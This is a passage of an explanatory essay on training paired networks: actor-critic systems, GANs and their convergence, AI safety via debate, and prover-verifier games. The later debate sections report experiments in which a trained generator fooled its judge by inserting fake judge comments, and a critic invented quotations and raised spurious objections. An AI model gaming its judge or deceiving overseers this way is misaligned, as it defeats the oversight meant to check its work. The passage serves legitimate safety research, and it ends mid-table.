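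The worked example with the summed losses supports that narrower claim, since the pair stopped pursuing the reward as soon as the actor's loss could change the critic's values. The formal results also allow both descriptions. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when they look at the parts separately, and Jørgensen and colleagues find one when they leave the critic out of the description and let it keep learning. Byrnes's calculator comparison fits the second description well, except that a calculator's errors do not depend on who uses it. Training an actor on a critic's values selects actions that the critic overvalues, so the critic becomes less reliable with use even if the actor cannot edit it.

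## Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has two parts, and one gains exactly what the other loses, unlike in an actor-critic pair. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and compared the two parts to counterfeiters and police. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D receives an image x, which is either a photograph from the training data or an image generated by G, and outputs D(x), the probability that x is a photograph.

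A single quantity determines both losses:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E is the average over photographs in the first term and over random inputs in the second. The generator's loss is V and the discriminator's loss is −V, so the game is zero-sum. The discriminator raises V by giving photographs high probabilities and generated images low ones, while the generator lowers V by producing images that the discriminator rates highly. The generator never receives a photograph and learns only from the slope of V, which is calculated back through the discriminator and shows how changing each pixel would affect the discriminator's output.

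If x is now a parameter of the generator and y a parameter of the discriminator, the two cross-terms of J for these losses are ∂²V/∂x∂y and −∂²V/∂x∂y. They have opposite signs, so the pair fails the single-function test unless both are zero. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) also notes that the joint update of a GAN is not the gradient of a single function. This is compatible with the best-known result about GANs, that the generator minimizes a single function, because that result assumes the discriminator is always at its best response.

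### The generator's objective against the best discriminator

Hold the generator fixed and consider one particular image. Let p be its probability among photographs and q its probability among generated images. The image contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to V. The slope of this expression in D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

D = p/(p + q).

Suppose there are only two possible images, a cat and a dog. Half the photographs are cats and half are dogs, but the generator produces cats 90% of the time. The best discriminator gives the cat a probability of 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, of being a photograph, and the dog 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. It is more likely to mistake a generated dog for a photograph, so the generator learns to produce more dogs.

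When Goodfellow and colleagues substitute the best discriminator into V, the result depends only on the generator:

C = −log 4 + 2 · JSD

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the photographs and the generated images. It is the average of how far each distribution is from an equal mixture of the two. This distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. In the example, the mixture is 70% cats. The photographs are 0.087 from it and the generated images 0.116, so the JSD is about 0.102 and C is about −1.18. The lowest possible value of C is −log 4, or about −1.39. The generator reaches it only by producing equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the best discriminator then outputs 1/2 for both.

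When the discriminator is at its best for the current generator, the generator's update follows the exact slope of C, even though the update treats the discriminator as fixed. The best discriminator changes with the generator, which adds a second term to the slope of C, but that term is zero because V is flat in D at its maximum. An actor's update that treats the critic as fixed can miss part of the slope of the reward, because the actor's and critic's losses are not each other's negatives.

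Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution converges to that of the data if the discriminator reaches its best response at every step and training adjusts the generator's distribution directly, instead of through a network's parameters. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) still presents the divergence result as conditional on an optimal discriminator. Under these conditions, the generator's state determines the discriminator's, so the discriminator no longer learns independently and the composite descends C as a single network would.

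A GAN needs its discriminator to keep up with its generator, whereas an actor-critic pair can work with either part learning faster. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the image that the discriminator rates highest, however varied the data are. This failure is now called mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that it happens if the generator trains too much between discriminator updates.

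### The Dirac-GAN

In practice the discriminator doesn't reach its best response. Goodfellow and colleagues considered full optimization at every step to require too much computation, and in their experiments they alternated one discriminator step with one generator step. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) studied training without full optimization in the Dirac-GAN, which has two parameters, θ and ψ. It is named after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. The data consist of a single point at 0, and the generator always outputs the point θ. The discriminator gives a point x the score ψx, where a high score marks the point as generated.

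Apart from a constant, V is now f(ψθ), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)). The joint update is

(f′(ψθ)ψ, −f′(ψθ)θ),

where f′(t) = 1/(1 + e^t), so f′(0) = 1/2. The only equilibrium is at θ = ψ = 0. There J has rows (0, 1/2) and (−1/2, 0), which is the pure rotation of the game xy at half strength. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the pair circles in the same way, with θ² + ψ² constant, if the steps are infinitely small.

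A few steps of size 1 from θ = 1 and ψ = 0 show why. In the first step, ψ rises by f′(0) × 1 = 0.5, while θ does not change because the discriminator has no slope yet. In the second step, f′(0.5) is about 0.38, so θ falls by 0.19 and ψ rises by 0.38. The table continues the calculation, and its last two columns repeat it with a penalty on the discriminator.

| Step | θ and ψ, no penalty | Distance from equilibrium | θ and ψ, with penalty | Distance from equilibrium |
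|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.81, 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.81, 0.38 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.52, 1.14 | 1.26 | 0.65, 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.12, 1.33 | 1.34 | 0.50, 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 5 | −0.50, 1.38 | 1.47 | 0.36, 0.23 | 0.43 |

Without the penalty, the generator has almost reached the data after four steps. By then the discriminator's slope is close to its steepest, so it pushes the generator past the data. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the generator overshoots in the opposite direction. As in the game xy, simultaneous steps of any size end farther from the equilibrium. When Mescheder and colleagues let the two parts take turns instead, the path settled into a stable cycle around the equilibrium.

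The divergence result does not help here. As long as θ is positive, a larger ψ always raises V, so no best discriminator exists. The JSD between two points is zero if they coincide and log 2 otherwise, however close they are. C is therefore flat everywhere except at the solution, so the generator could not descend it.

The Wasserstein GAN replaces the JSD with a distance that shrinks steadily as the points approach each other, and it limits how steep the discriminator can be. This works if the discriminator trains to convergence after every generator step. But in the Dirac-GAN, the best ψ jumps from −1 to 1 as θ changes sign, and a discriminator with a fixed number of updates per generator step cannot follow the jump. Mescheder and colleagues show that the Wasserstein GAN generally does not converge in this case either.

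Mescheder and colleagues consider the two-parameter example typical of GANs trained on images because photographs occupy only a thin subset of all possible arrangements of pixels. A discriminator can slope steeply in directions that lead away from this subset without misjudging any photograph, so nothing pushes it to become flat. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had earlier proved that GANs converge near the equilibrium if the data spread smoothly over the whole space.

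### Damping the rotation with a gradient penalty

The remedy is to penalize the discriminator's slope. In the Dirac-GAN, this adds γψ²/2 to the discriminator's loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. At the equilibrium, J then has rows (0, 1/2) and (−1/2, γ). Its symmetric part, previously zero, now has the entry γ for the discriminator's own parameter, which damps the motion. Its antisymmetric part, the source of the rotation, is unchanged. With γ = 1, shown in the last two columns of the table, θ is about 0.04 and ψ about 0.03 after ten steps.

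Convergence is slow if the penalty strength γ is too low or too high. Near the equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks at a rate of about 0.5 per unit of training time when γ = 1. The rate is only 0.05 when γ = 0.1, because there is too little damping. It is about 0.025 when γ = 10, because the penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator has hardly any slope to follow.

Mescheder and colleagues call γ = 1 the critical value because the path no longer circles from there on. By the definition used here, training still has a rotational part, since the cross-terms are still 1/2 and −1/2. Their claim that training then behaves like a normal optimization problem with no rotational component is therefore not quite right. Heavy friction stops the path from completing a turn, but the pair still does not descend one function.

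For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions of the penalty. R₁ penalizes the discriminator's slope at real images, and R₂ penalizes its slope at generated images. They proved that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the generator can match the data. In their image experiments, which included all 1,000 ImageNet classes, training without a penalty quickly led to mode collapse, while training with R₁ remained stable.

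### The non-saturating loss

Most GANs do not use the zero-sum loss. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes generated images. If it gives one of them a 0.01 probability of being real, the slope of log(1 − D(G(z))) with respect to the discriminator's logit is only 0.01 in size, so the generator barely learns. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator minimize −log D(G(z)), called the non-saturating loss, which has a slope of 0.99 in size at the same point.

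With this change, the losses no longer sum to a constant. For one generated image, the discriminator's loss is −log(1 − D) and the generator's is −log D. They sum to 1.39 when D is 0.5 and to 4.62 when D is 0.01, because the generator's loss rises by far more than the discriminator's falls as the discriminator becomes more confident that the image is fake.

The generator's target also changes. Against the best discriminator, its update follows the slope of twice the KL divergence from the half-and-half mixture to the photographs. In the example with cats and dogs, this quantity is about 0.16, compared with 0.20 for twice the JSD. Like the JSD, it reaches zero only when the generator matches the data. So in this limit the composite still descends one function, although its losses are no longer opposed.

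When the two networks learn at similar speeds, the new loss barely affects the rotation. In the Dirac-GAN, J is the same at the equilibrium as with the zero-sum loss. Mescheder and colleagues found that the pair converges with infinitely small steps, but extremely slowly. A rough calculation near the equilibrium suggests that each tenfold reduction in the distance to it takes about a hundred times as long as the previous one.

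### Cycling in larger networks

Letcher and colleagues tested whether larger networks also cycle. Their data were points in a plane, grouped in 16 clusters on a four-by-four grid so that any clusters the generator missed would be easy to see. Both networks had six layers of 384 neurons. They tried a range of learning rates for each method and judged the results by eye after 8,000 training steps.

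With ordinary simultaneous updates, the generator covered only some of the clusters and later switched from one group to another. Letcher and colleagues compare this switching to the circling in their two-parameter game. With symplectic gradient adjustment, which turns the joint update toward the equilibrium, the generator converged to all 16 clusters. Consensus optimization, an older correction, did about as well.

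In another test, the data formed a single round cloud in 75 dimensions, with a spread of 1.0 in every direction, so there were no separate clusters to miss. An ordinary GAN learned the spread in one direction and almost none of it in the other 74, whereas the adjusted GAN learned a spread between 0.6 and 1.5 in all 75. Since the adjustment works on the antisymmetric part of J, its success suggests that rotation caused much of the trouble. However, both tests are small, and the adjustment needs extra passes through the networks at every step.

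Berard and colleagues looked for rotation in GANs trained on a simple artificial dataset, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They used the non-saturating loss and a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty. For each trained GAN, they drew a straight line from the starting parameters to the final ones and measured the angle between this line and the joint update. In ordinary descent, the update points along the line toward the solution and reverses beyond it. In a rotation, the update is perpendicular to the line except close to the solution. Every GAN showed signs of rotation, in most cases combined with attraction toward the final point.

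### Resting points that are not equilibria

Berard and colleagues also found that the generator always ended training at a saddle point of its own loss, where some changes to its parameters would have lowered the loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed. The trained GANs were therefore not even at a local Nash equilibrium, although most were at stable points and produced good images.

A zero-sum game with two parameters shows how this can happen. Let the generator's loss be

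V = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²,

and let the discriminator's loss be −V. The joint update is (−x + 2y, −2x + 2y), and with small steps the pair spirals into the origin. But if y stays at 0, the generator's loss is −x²/2, which is highest at the origin, so any movement of x would lower it. The discriminator's response keeps the generator in place. When x moves, y moves toward x, and at y = x the generator's loss is x²/2, which is lowest at the origin. Berard and colleagues compare the effect to a ball on a saddle that rotates fast enough to keep the ball from rolling off.

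The comparison implies that the ball should roll off when the saddle stops. In the example, if y is frozen at 0 and x starts at 0.01, each step of size 0.1 increases x by 10%, and x exceeds 1 after 50 steps. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, ran this experiment on real GANs. They trained three standard types on handwritten digits and on photographs of celebrities, each for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. In all six cases, the generator's loss fell quickly while its images lost all their quality.

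Farnia and Ozdaglar also prove that some GANs have no Nash equilibrium. If the generator can reproduce the data exactly, an equilibrium exists in which the discriminator gives every image the same score. Practical generators usually cannot reproduce the data exactly, partly because engineers restrict them to keep training stable.

Farnia and Ozdaglar consider a case in which the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation above 1, while the generator can produce bell curves with any centre but a standard deviation of at most 1. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 2, and the generator matches them as closely as it can, with the correct centre and a standard deviation of 1. The best discriminator then gives a point at the centre a probability of 1/3 of being real, a point two units away 0.69 and a point three units away 0.94. With this discriminator fixed, the generator gains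 by moving its whole output to one side, after which the discriminator learns to reject that side. The generator closest to the data is therefore not part of any equilibrium. The result depends on the kind of restriction, and Farnia and Ozdaglar show that an equilibrium does exist for two Wasserstein losses when the generator's curves are too wide instead of too narrow.

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) propose the proximal equilibrium as an alternative to the Nash equilibrium. It evaluates a change to the generator after the discriminator has responded, and the discriminator is penalized for large responses. For Wasserstein GANs, they prove that the best generator is part of such an equilibrium. The proximal equilibrium also fits their experiments better than the Nash equilibrium does, because the trained generators were stable only while the discriminator could respond.

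### Two learning rates

In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) apply speed separation to GANs by making the generator learn more slowly than the discriminator. They assume that the discriminator converges for any fixed generator, and that the generator converges if the discriminator has fully adjusted to it at every step. Under these assumptions, an earlier theorem by Vivek Borkar implies that the pair converges.

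The title of their paper says that it converges to a local Nash equilibrium, but their assumptions don't guarantee this. The game V = −x²/2 + 2xy − y² is a counterexample. Its discriminator converges to y = x and its generator then converges to zero, but the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. The theorem guarantees convergence to a point that is stable when the discriminator responds, and Berard and colleagues later observed such points.

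In the Dirac-GAN, the assumption about the discriminator fails because no best discriminator exists. Making the discriminator learn k times faster only stretches the circle into an ellipse on which kθ² + ψ² is constant. Mescheder and colleagues likewise found that training the generator and discriminator at different speeds did not help in the Dirac-GAN.

In experiments, separate learning rates improved the images. Heusel and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which they introduced in the same paper. FID uses a network trained to recognize objects to extract features from real and generated images, then compares the averages of those features and how they vary together. Lower values are better. With a standard GAN, separate learning rates reduced the best FID from 21.4 to 12.5 on celebrity faces and from 70.4 to 57.5 on bedrooms, but only from 37.7 to 36.9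 on CIFAR-10. With a Wasserstein GAN, they reduced the best FID on bedrooms from 20.5 to 9.5.

These results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they appear. In the experiments with the standard GAN, the generator's learning rate was 5 to 50 times the discriminator's. Heusel and colleagues reply, correctly, that learning rates do not directly measure how much one network disturbs the other, but this means the experiments mainly show the benefit of tuning the two rates separately.

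### Adversarial training since 2025

Most of this evidence comes from older networks. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, have since replaced GANs as the usual image generators, partly because GANs had a reputation for unstable training. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that this reputation is out of date. Their model, R3GAN, uses a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one, so the generator cannot succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary. It combines this loss with both gradient penalties, R₁ and R₂.

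Huang and colleagues tested the combination on images made of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible types. With R₁ alone, training broke down early for both the classic and relative losses, and changing the penalty's strength did not help with the relative loss. With both penalties, training was stable, and the generator produced 693 of the types with the classic loss and all 1,000 with the relative loss.

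Huang and colleagues prove that the relative loss converges near the equilibrium with either penalty, but R₁ alone still fails because training starts far from the equilibrium. Early in training, generated images look nothing like photographs, so R₁, which penalizes the discriminator's slope only at photographs, barely restrains its slope at generated images.

R3GAN's stable loss made it possible to remove many of the special tricks in StyleGAN2, a leading earlier GAN, and to use a more modern network. On a standard set of faces, R3GAN lowered the FID from StyleGAN2's 3.78 to 2.75. A diffusion model on the same data scored 4.98 and needed 200 passes through its network for each image, compared with one for R3GAN. The R3GAN paper did not include tests on high-resolution ImageNet or on generating images from text. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small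 Datasets* (2025) used R3GAN to generate images of embryos, for which few training examples exist.

Discriminators are also still used inside larger systems. Developers often train the networks that compress images for diffusion models partly against a discriminator. In January 2025, ByteDance researchers used adversarial training to turn a video diffusion model into one that generates two seconds of video in a single step. They added an approximate R₁ penalty to keep the training stable. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers trained a discriminator to tell a smaller language model's answers from those of GPT-5, and used its score as the smaller model's reward. Because text consists of separate words, gradients can't pass from the discriminator to the generator, so the generator has to learn by reinforcement.

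### An actor that cannot affect its reward

Almost a decade earlier, Pfau and Vinyals (2016) argued in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* that a GAN is already a kind of actor-critic system. In their version, the actor's action is to set every pixel of an image. The environment then randomly presents either this image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real and 0 if it is not. The critic predicts the reward from the image, which is the discriminator's task.

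Treating a GAN as an actor-critic method requires some changes to the usual design. The actor must not see what the environment is about to show, or it could copy a real image. It also must not learn from rounds in which the environment shows a real image. The critic must use the discriminator's loss instead of the usual squared error.

The actor in this environment cannot influence its reward. The environment chooses at random which image to show, so the expected reward is 1/2 and its true slope is zero, whatever the actor draws. The critic cannot detect this from examples because it learns only which features tend to accompany a reward. When the actor adds those features to its images, they stop predicting the reward, so the critic lowers its estimate and the actor has to switch to others. According to Pfau and Vinyals, this is why the pair becomes adversarial even though the design of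 an actor-critic system does not require conflict.

An ordinary actor sometimes exploits errors in its critic's value estimates. In a GAN, the generator is the actor, and all its gains come from such errors, because every image it could draw has the same correct value. An ordinary actor that observes the full state can also act optimally without randomness, whereas a successful generator has to keep producing varied images. Actor-critic systems often train the critic on a store of past actions, but when Pfau and Vinyals tried this with GANs, the generator did not learn the correct distribution even in simple cases.

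### Both tests applied to the pair

The reward in this environment cannot be the composite's goal, so the obvious candidate for the single-agent test is a decision-maker that chooses the distribution of images with the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) from the data. Suppose someone replaces the training photographs of cats with photographs of dogs. If the generator can reproduce either set, it matches the new photographs at the only equilibrium, as the single-agent model predicts. The description can omit the discriminator, as it could the critic.

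The test may have no answer when the generator cannot match the data, because Jørgensen and colleagues require every part to settle on a best response, and Farnia and Ozdaglar's example has no such state. If the discriminator instead responds after each choice by the generator, the generator minimizes C and the prediction is correct again. This is also the condition under which the pair passes the single-function test. When the two learn at similar speeds, the pair fails that test with the zero-sum loss, and in the Dirac-GAN it also fails with the non-saturating loss and with a gradient penalty. The single-agent model's prediction can still be right about where training ends if friction brings the pair to rest at the data. Without friction, the Dirac-GAN never settles, so the prediction is wrong even before anything is changed.

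Freezing the discriminator does more damage than freezing a critic. A frozen critic with accurate values still leads the actor to the best action until the rewards change. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's six experiments, the data stayed the same, but the generator moved away from them as soon as the discriminator stopped learning. The composite pursues the goal of matching the data only while the discriminator keeps responding to the generator, because a trained discriminator does not contain that goal in the way that an accurate critic contains the values of actions.

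## Debate and prover-verifier training

A discriminator learns from images labelled as real or generated. Nobody can supply such labels for many of the questions people would like to ask an AI system, such as whether a proof of several thousand pages contains a mistake. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue about such questions while a person decides which one wins.

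Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Each debater's reward is its probability of winning, so one gains what the other loses. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second responds that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to follow only this line of argument. The debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so the rules don't force either to lie. After training, the designers can ask for an answer and skip the debate.

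### Why honesty should win

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, the best response to a false statement is to expose it, and the best opening answer is one with no flaw to expose. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters would then tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, but they think the claim needs to be tested by experiment.

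A theorem shows how much a limited judge could achieve with ideal debaters. The judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If a model proposes solutions for it to check, it can handle the class NP, which contains P. If it judges a debate of polynomial length between perfect players, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

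For example, suppose a debater claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The debater must split the claim, so it says that there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The opponent challenges the second half, which contains only 11 and 13. The debater then has to divide its three claimed primes between two smaller ranges, and the opponent again challenges a false count. After four challenges, the debater is claiming that a single number, such as 9, is prime, which the judge can check. For primes up to a billion, about 30 challenges are enough.

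The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs. Irving and colleagues also compare debate to the board game Go, where a novice who can't evaluate a move can still read the final score. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) cautions that few problems are two-player zero-sum games by default.

In 2018, language models could not yet argue well enough to test debate, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. They trained a judge to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen pixels of its ink, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other had to claim a false one. They then took turns revealing six pixels in total. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though an image counted as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.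 With four pixels, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2%, and the honest debater won 85.2% of the time.

Part of this improvement comes from the rules, because the judge chose among ten digits without a debate but only two with a debate. When the judge chose among all ten after a debate and any mistake counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time with six pixels. A search program, rather than trained debaters, chose each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations, so the experiment tested whether near-perfect play favours honesty, not whether training would find such play.

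### What the debaters jointly optimize

A simple game illustrates the debaters' incentives. Both debaters know the right answer, and each either states it or lies. If only one lies, the judge detects the lie with probability p and the honest debater wins. If the judge misses it, the liar wins. If both debaters make the same choice, each wins half the time. The table gives the first debater's chance of winning.

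| | Second debater is honest | Second debater lies |
|---|---|---|
| First debater is honest | 0.5 | p |
| First debater lies | 1 − p | 0.5 |

Suppose an honest debater beats a liar with probability p. If p is 0.7, honesty is the better strategy against either kind of opponent. It wins 50% of debates against an honest debater, where lying would win 30%, and 70% against a liar, where lying would win 50%. If p is 0.4, lying is better against both. The best strategy changes at p = 0.5. Each debater wins half its debates at either equilibrium, so the win rate can't be used to tell whether the debaters are honest.

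Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second debaters are honest. The first debater's chance of winning is

½ + (p − ½)(x − y),

and the second's is one minus this. Each chance has a slope of p − ½ in the debater's own parameter, and neither slope depends on the opponent. Both cross-terms are therefore zero, and this zero-sum composite passes the single-function test. Together the debaters climb the function (p − ½)(x + y). If p is above one half, this function rises with the honesty of both debaters, although neither receives a reward for honesty. If p is below one half, it rises as they lie more.

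The composite also passes the single-agent test, but its goal is the judge's approval, not the truth. If the designers swapped a judge with p = 0.7 for one with p = 0.4, both debaters would learn to give false answers to the same questions. Modeling the composite as a single agent that seeks the answer the judge is more likely to accept would predict this change, provided the debaters have reached equilibrium.

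In a real debate, p also depends on how well the liar hides the flaw and how well the opponent exposes it. The value of each skill depends on the other, so the cross-terms are no longer zero. They have opposite signs, which means training can cycle. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. In the small game, this forgetting would correspond to p falling from 0.7 to 0.4.

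The probability p also varies by question. In the digit experiment, the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest debater could reveal only ink, so it could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. A judge with high average accuracy can therefore still reward lying on some kinds of questions, and debaters trained long enough may find them.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

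A more fundamental objection is that a debater can know that an argument is false and still be unable to refute it. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can use a fast test to confirm that the number is not prime, so at least one claim must be false. But finding the false claim means finding a factor, and no known method can do this quickly for such large numbers. If only one interval contains a factor, the opponent has a one in ten chance of guessing it. After a second round of subdivision, the chance is one in a hundred. The dishonest debater therefore usually wins, despite knowing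 no more than the opponent about where the flaw is.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a zero-sum game in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that this design avoids obfuscation by no longer splitting claims into smaller ones. The debaters must instead write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which loses much of the efficiency of debate.

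Brown-Cohen and colleagues still have a prover divide its claim into subclaims, but they change the opponent's task. The opponent, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It is rewarded in proportion to the error if it names the right direction and penalized if it names the wrong one. The process repeats within the chosen subclaim until a person can check what remains.

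Suppose a dishonest prover offers four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which one. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 0.75 but also states that they can't all be true, so the original claim fails. If the prover bets that one of the estimates is too low, it gains 0.25 with probability 0.75 and loses 0.75 with probability 0.25. The expected gain is zero for this bet and for the opposite one. The estimator no longer has to find the false subclaim, because the prover now has to find an error in the estimates.

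Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover, including a dishonest one, some estimator can keep the prover's gains low without using vastly more computation. Their bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each step must have few subclaims.

An honest prover is sure of winning only under two further assumptions, that it can correctly answer every subquestion in its argument and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning this majority requires a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, so ρ is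 4. If there is no stable way to divide a true claim, the protocol rejects it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer error. They define stability using each subclaim's separate probability of being wrong, after finding that an earlier definition had introduced an error into their main theorem.

The honest prover's guaranteed expected reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of division. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, small enough that noisy training could easily miss it. The theorem also describes an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then responds. In ordinary training, the estimator has to keep up with a changing prover, much as a GAN's discriminator has to keep up with its generator, and the theorem does not show that it will. One advantage over the small game is that designers can tell training has failed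 if the prover's average reward stays below a known threshold.

### Experiments with trained debaters

Most debate experiments instruct existing models to argue, so they do not show how training would change them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. During training, the debater's win rate against its own earlier and later versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A consultant, which is a model trained to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent, became more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

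Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debaters and 68% with a single consultant. When it read two consultants side by side, who argued for different answers without seeing each other's case, it was right 75% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing both sides, and little came from refutation, which the argument for honesty relies on. Training still improved the debaters. They quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, and the arguments that persuaded the trained judge also persuaded another model. The consultant's methods transferred less well, which suggests that it had learned the weaknesses of one judge.

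Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained much stronger models on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A generator writes a solution and a critic argues that it is wrong. A weaker judge, which is not trained, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes go to the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Training did not use the correct answers, so they could use them afterwards to check whether the models had learned mathematics or how to fool the judge.

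Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate and the judge's verdicts agreed less with the truth. Kenton and colleagues found that with a critic, the correlation between the verdicts and the truth stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and then held up. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

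The difference at the peak is small and comes from a handful of training runs. The generator also learned more slowly in the debate runs, with a quarter of the learning rate and half of each batch, which by itself could have delayed its attempts to fool the judge. Training the critic did seem to matter, since preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. The frozen discriminators in Farnia and Ozdaglar's GANs failed for a similar reason, since a model can learn to exploit an opponent that has stopped learning.

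The critic was also dishonest. Without a word limit, it swayed the judge with ever longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues consider this outcome the likely default for debate training and prevented it by limiting critiques to 150 words. Even then, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them with quibbles, because its reward was one minus the generator's. When the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply made the weaker judge more reliable but also made the generator more aggressive. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which the generator's accuracy rose while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

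Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by pitting checkpoints from different stages of training against each other, since the win rate could stay steady while both players kept changing. The critic clearly improved over roughly the first 25% of training and the generator over about the first 40%. After that, both may have stopped improving, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

Other recent studies examine when debate helps a judge, using models instructed to argue but not trained for it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a benefit in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*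 (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people's accuracy on little-known scientific topics rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Debate can therefore raise or lower a judge's accuracy depending on the judge, and training debaters would then reinforce whichever way of arguing wins.

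### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains the judge as well as the model being judged, whereas in a debate the judge usually stays fixed while the debaters learn its weaknesses. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* to make solutions to grade-school mathematics problems easier to check. They had found that a model rewarded only for correct answers became accurate but wrote solutions that people struggled to follow.

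A small model, the verifier, scores each solution. A larger model, the prover, should write solutions that the verifier accepts. Depending on its prompt, these should be correct (the helpful role) or wrong (the sneaky role). Unlike the debate experiments, this method requires known answers during training.

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. Its loss for a pair is −log σ(V₁ − V₂), where V₁ is its score for the correct solution, V₂ is its score for the wrong one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The loss is 0.31 if the correct solution scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. A small extra term keeps the scores centred on zero.

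The prover's reward depends on its role, whether its answer is correct, and how far the solution's score exceeds the average for the prover's other solutions to the same problem.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
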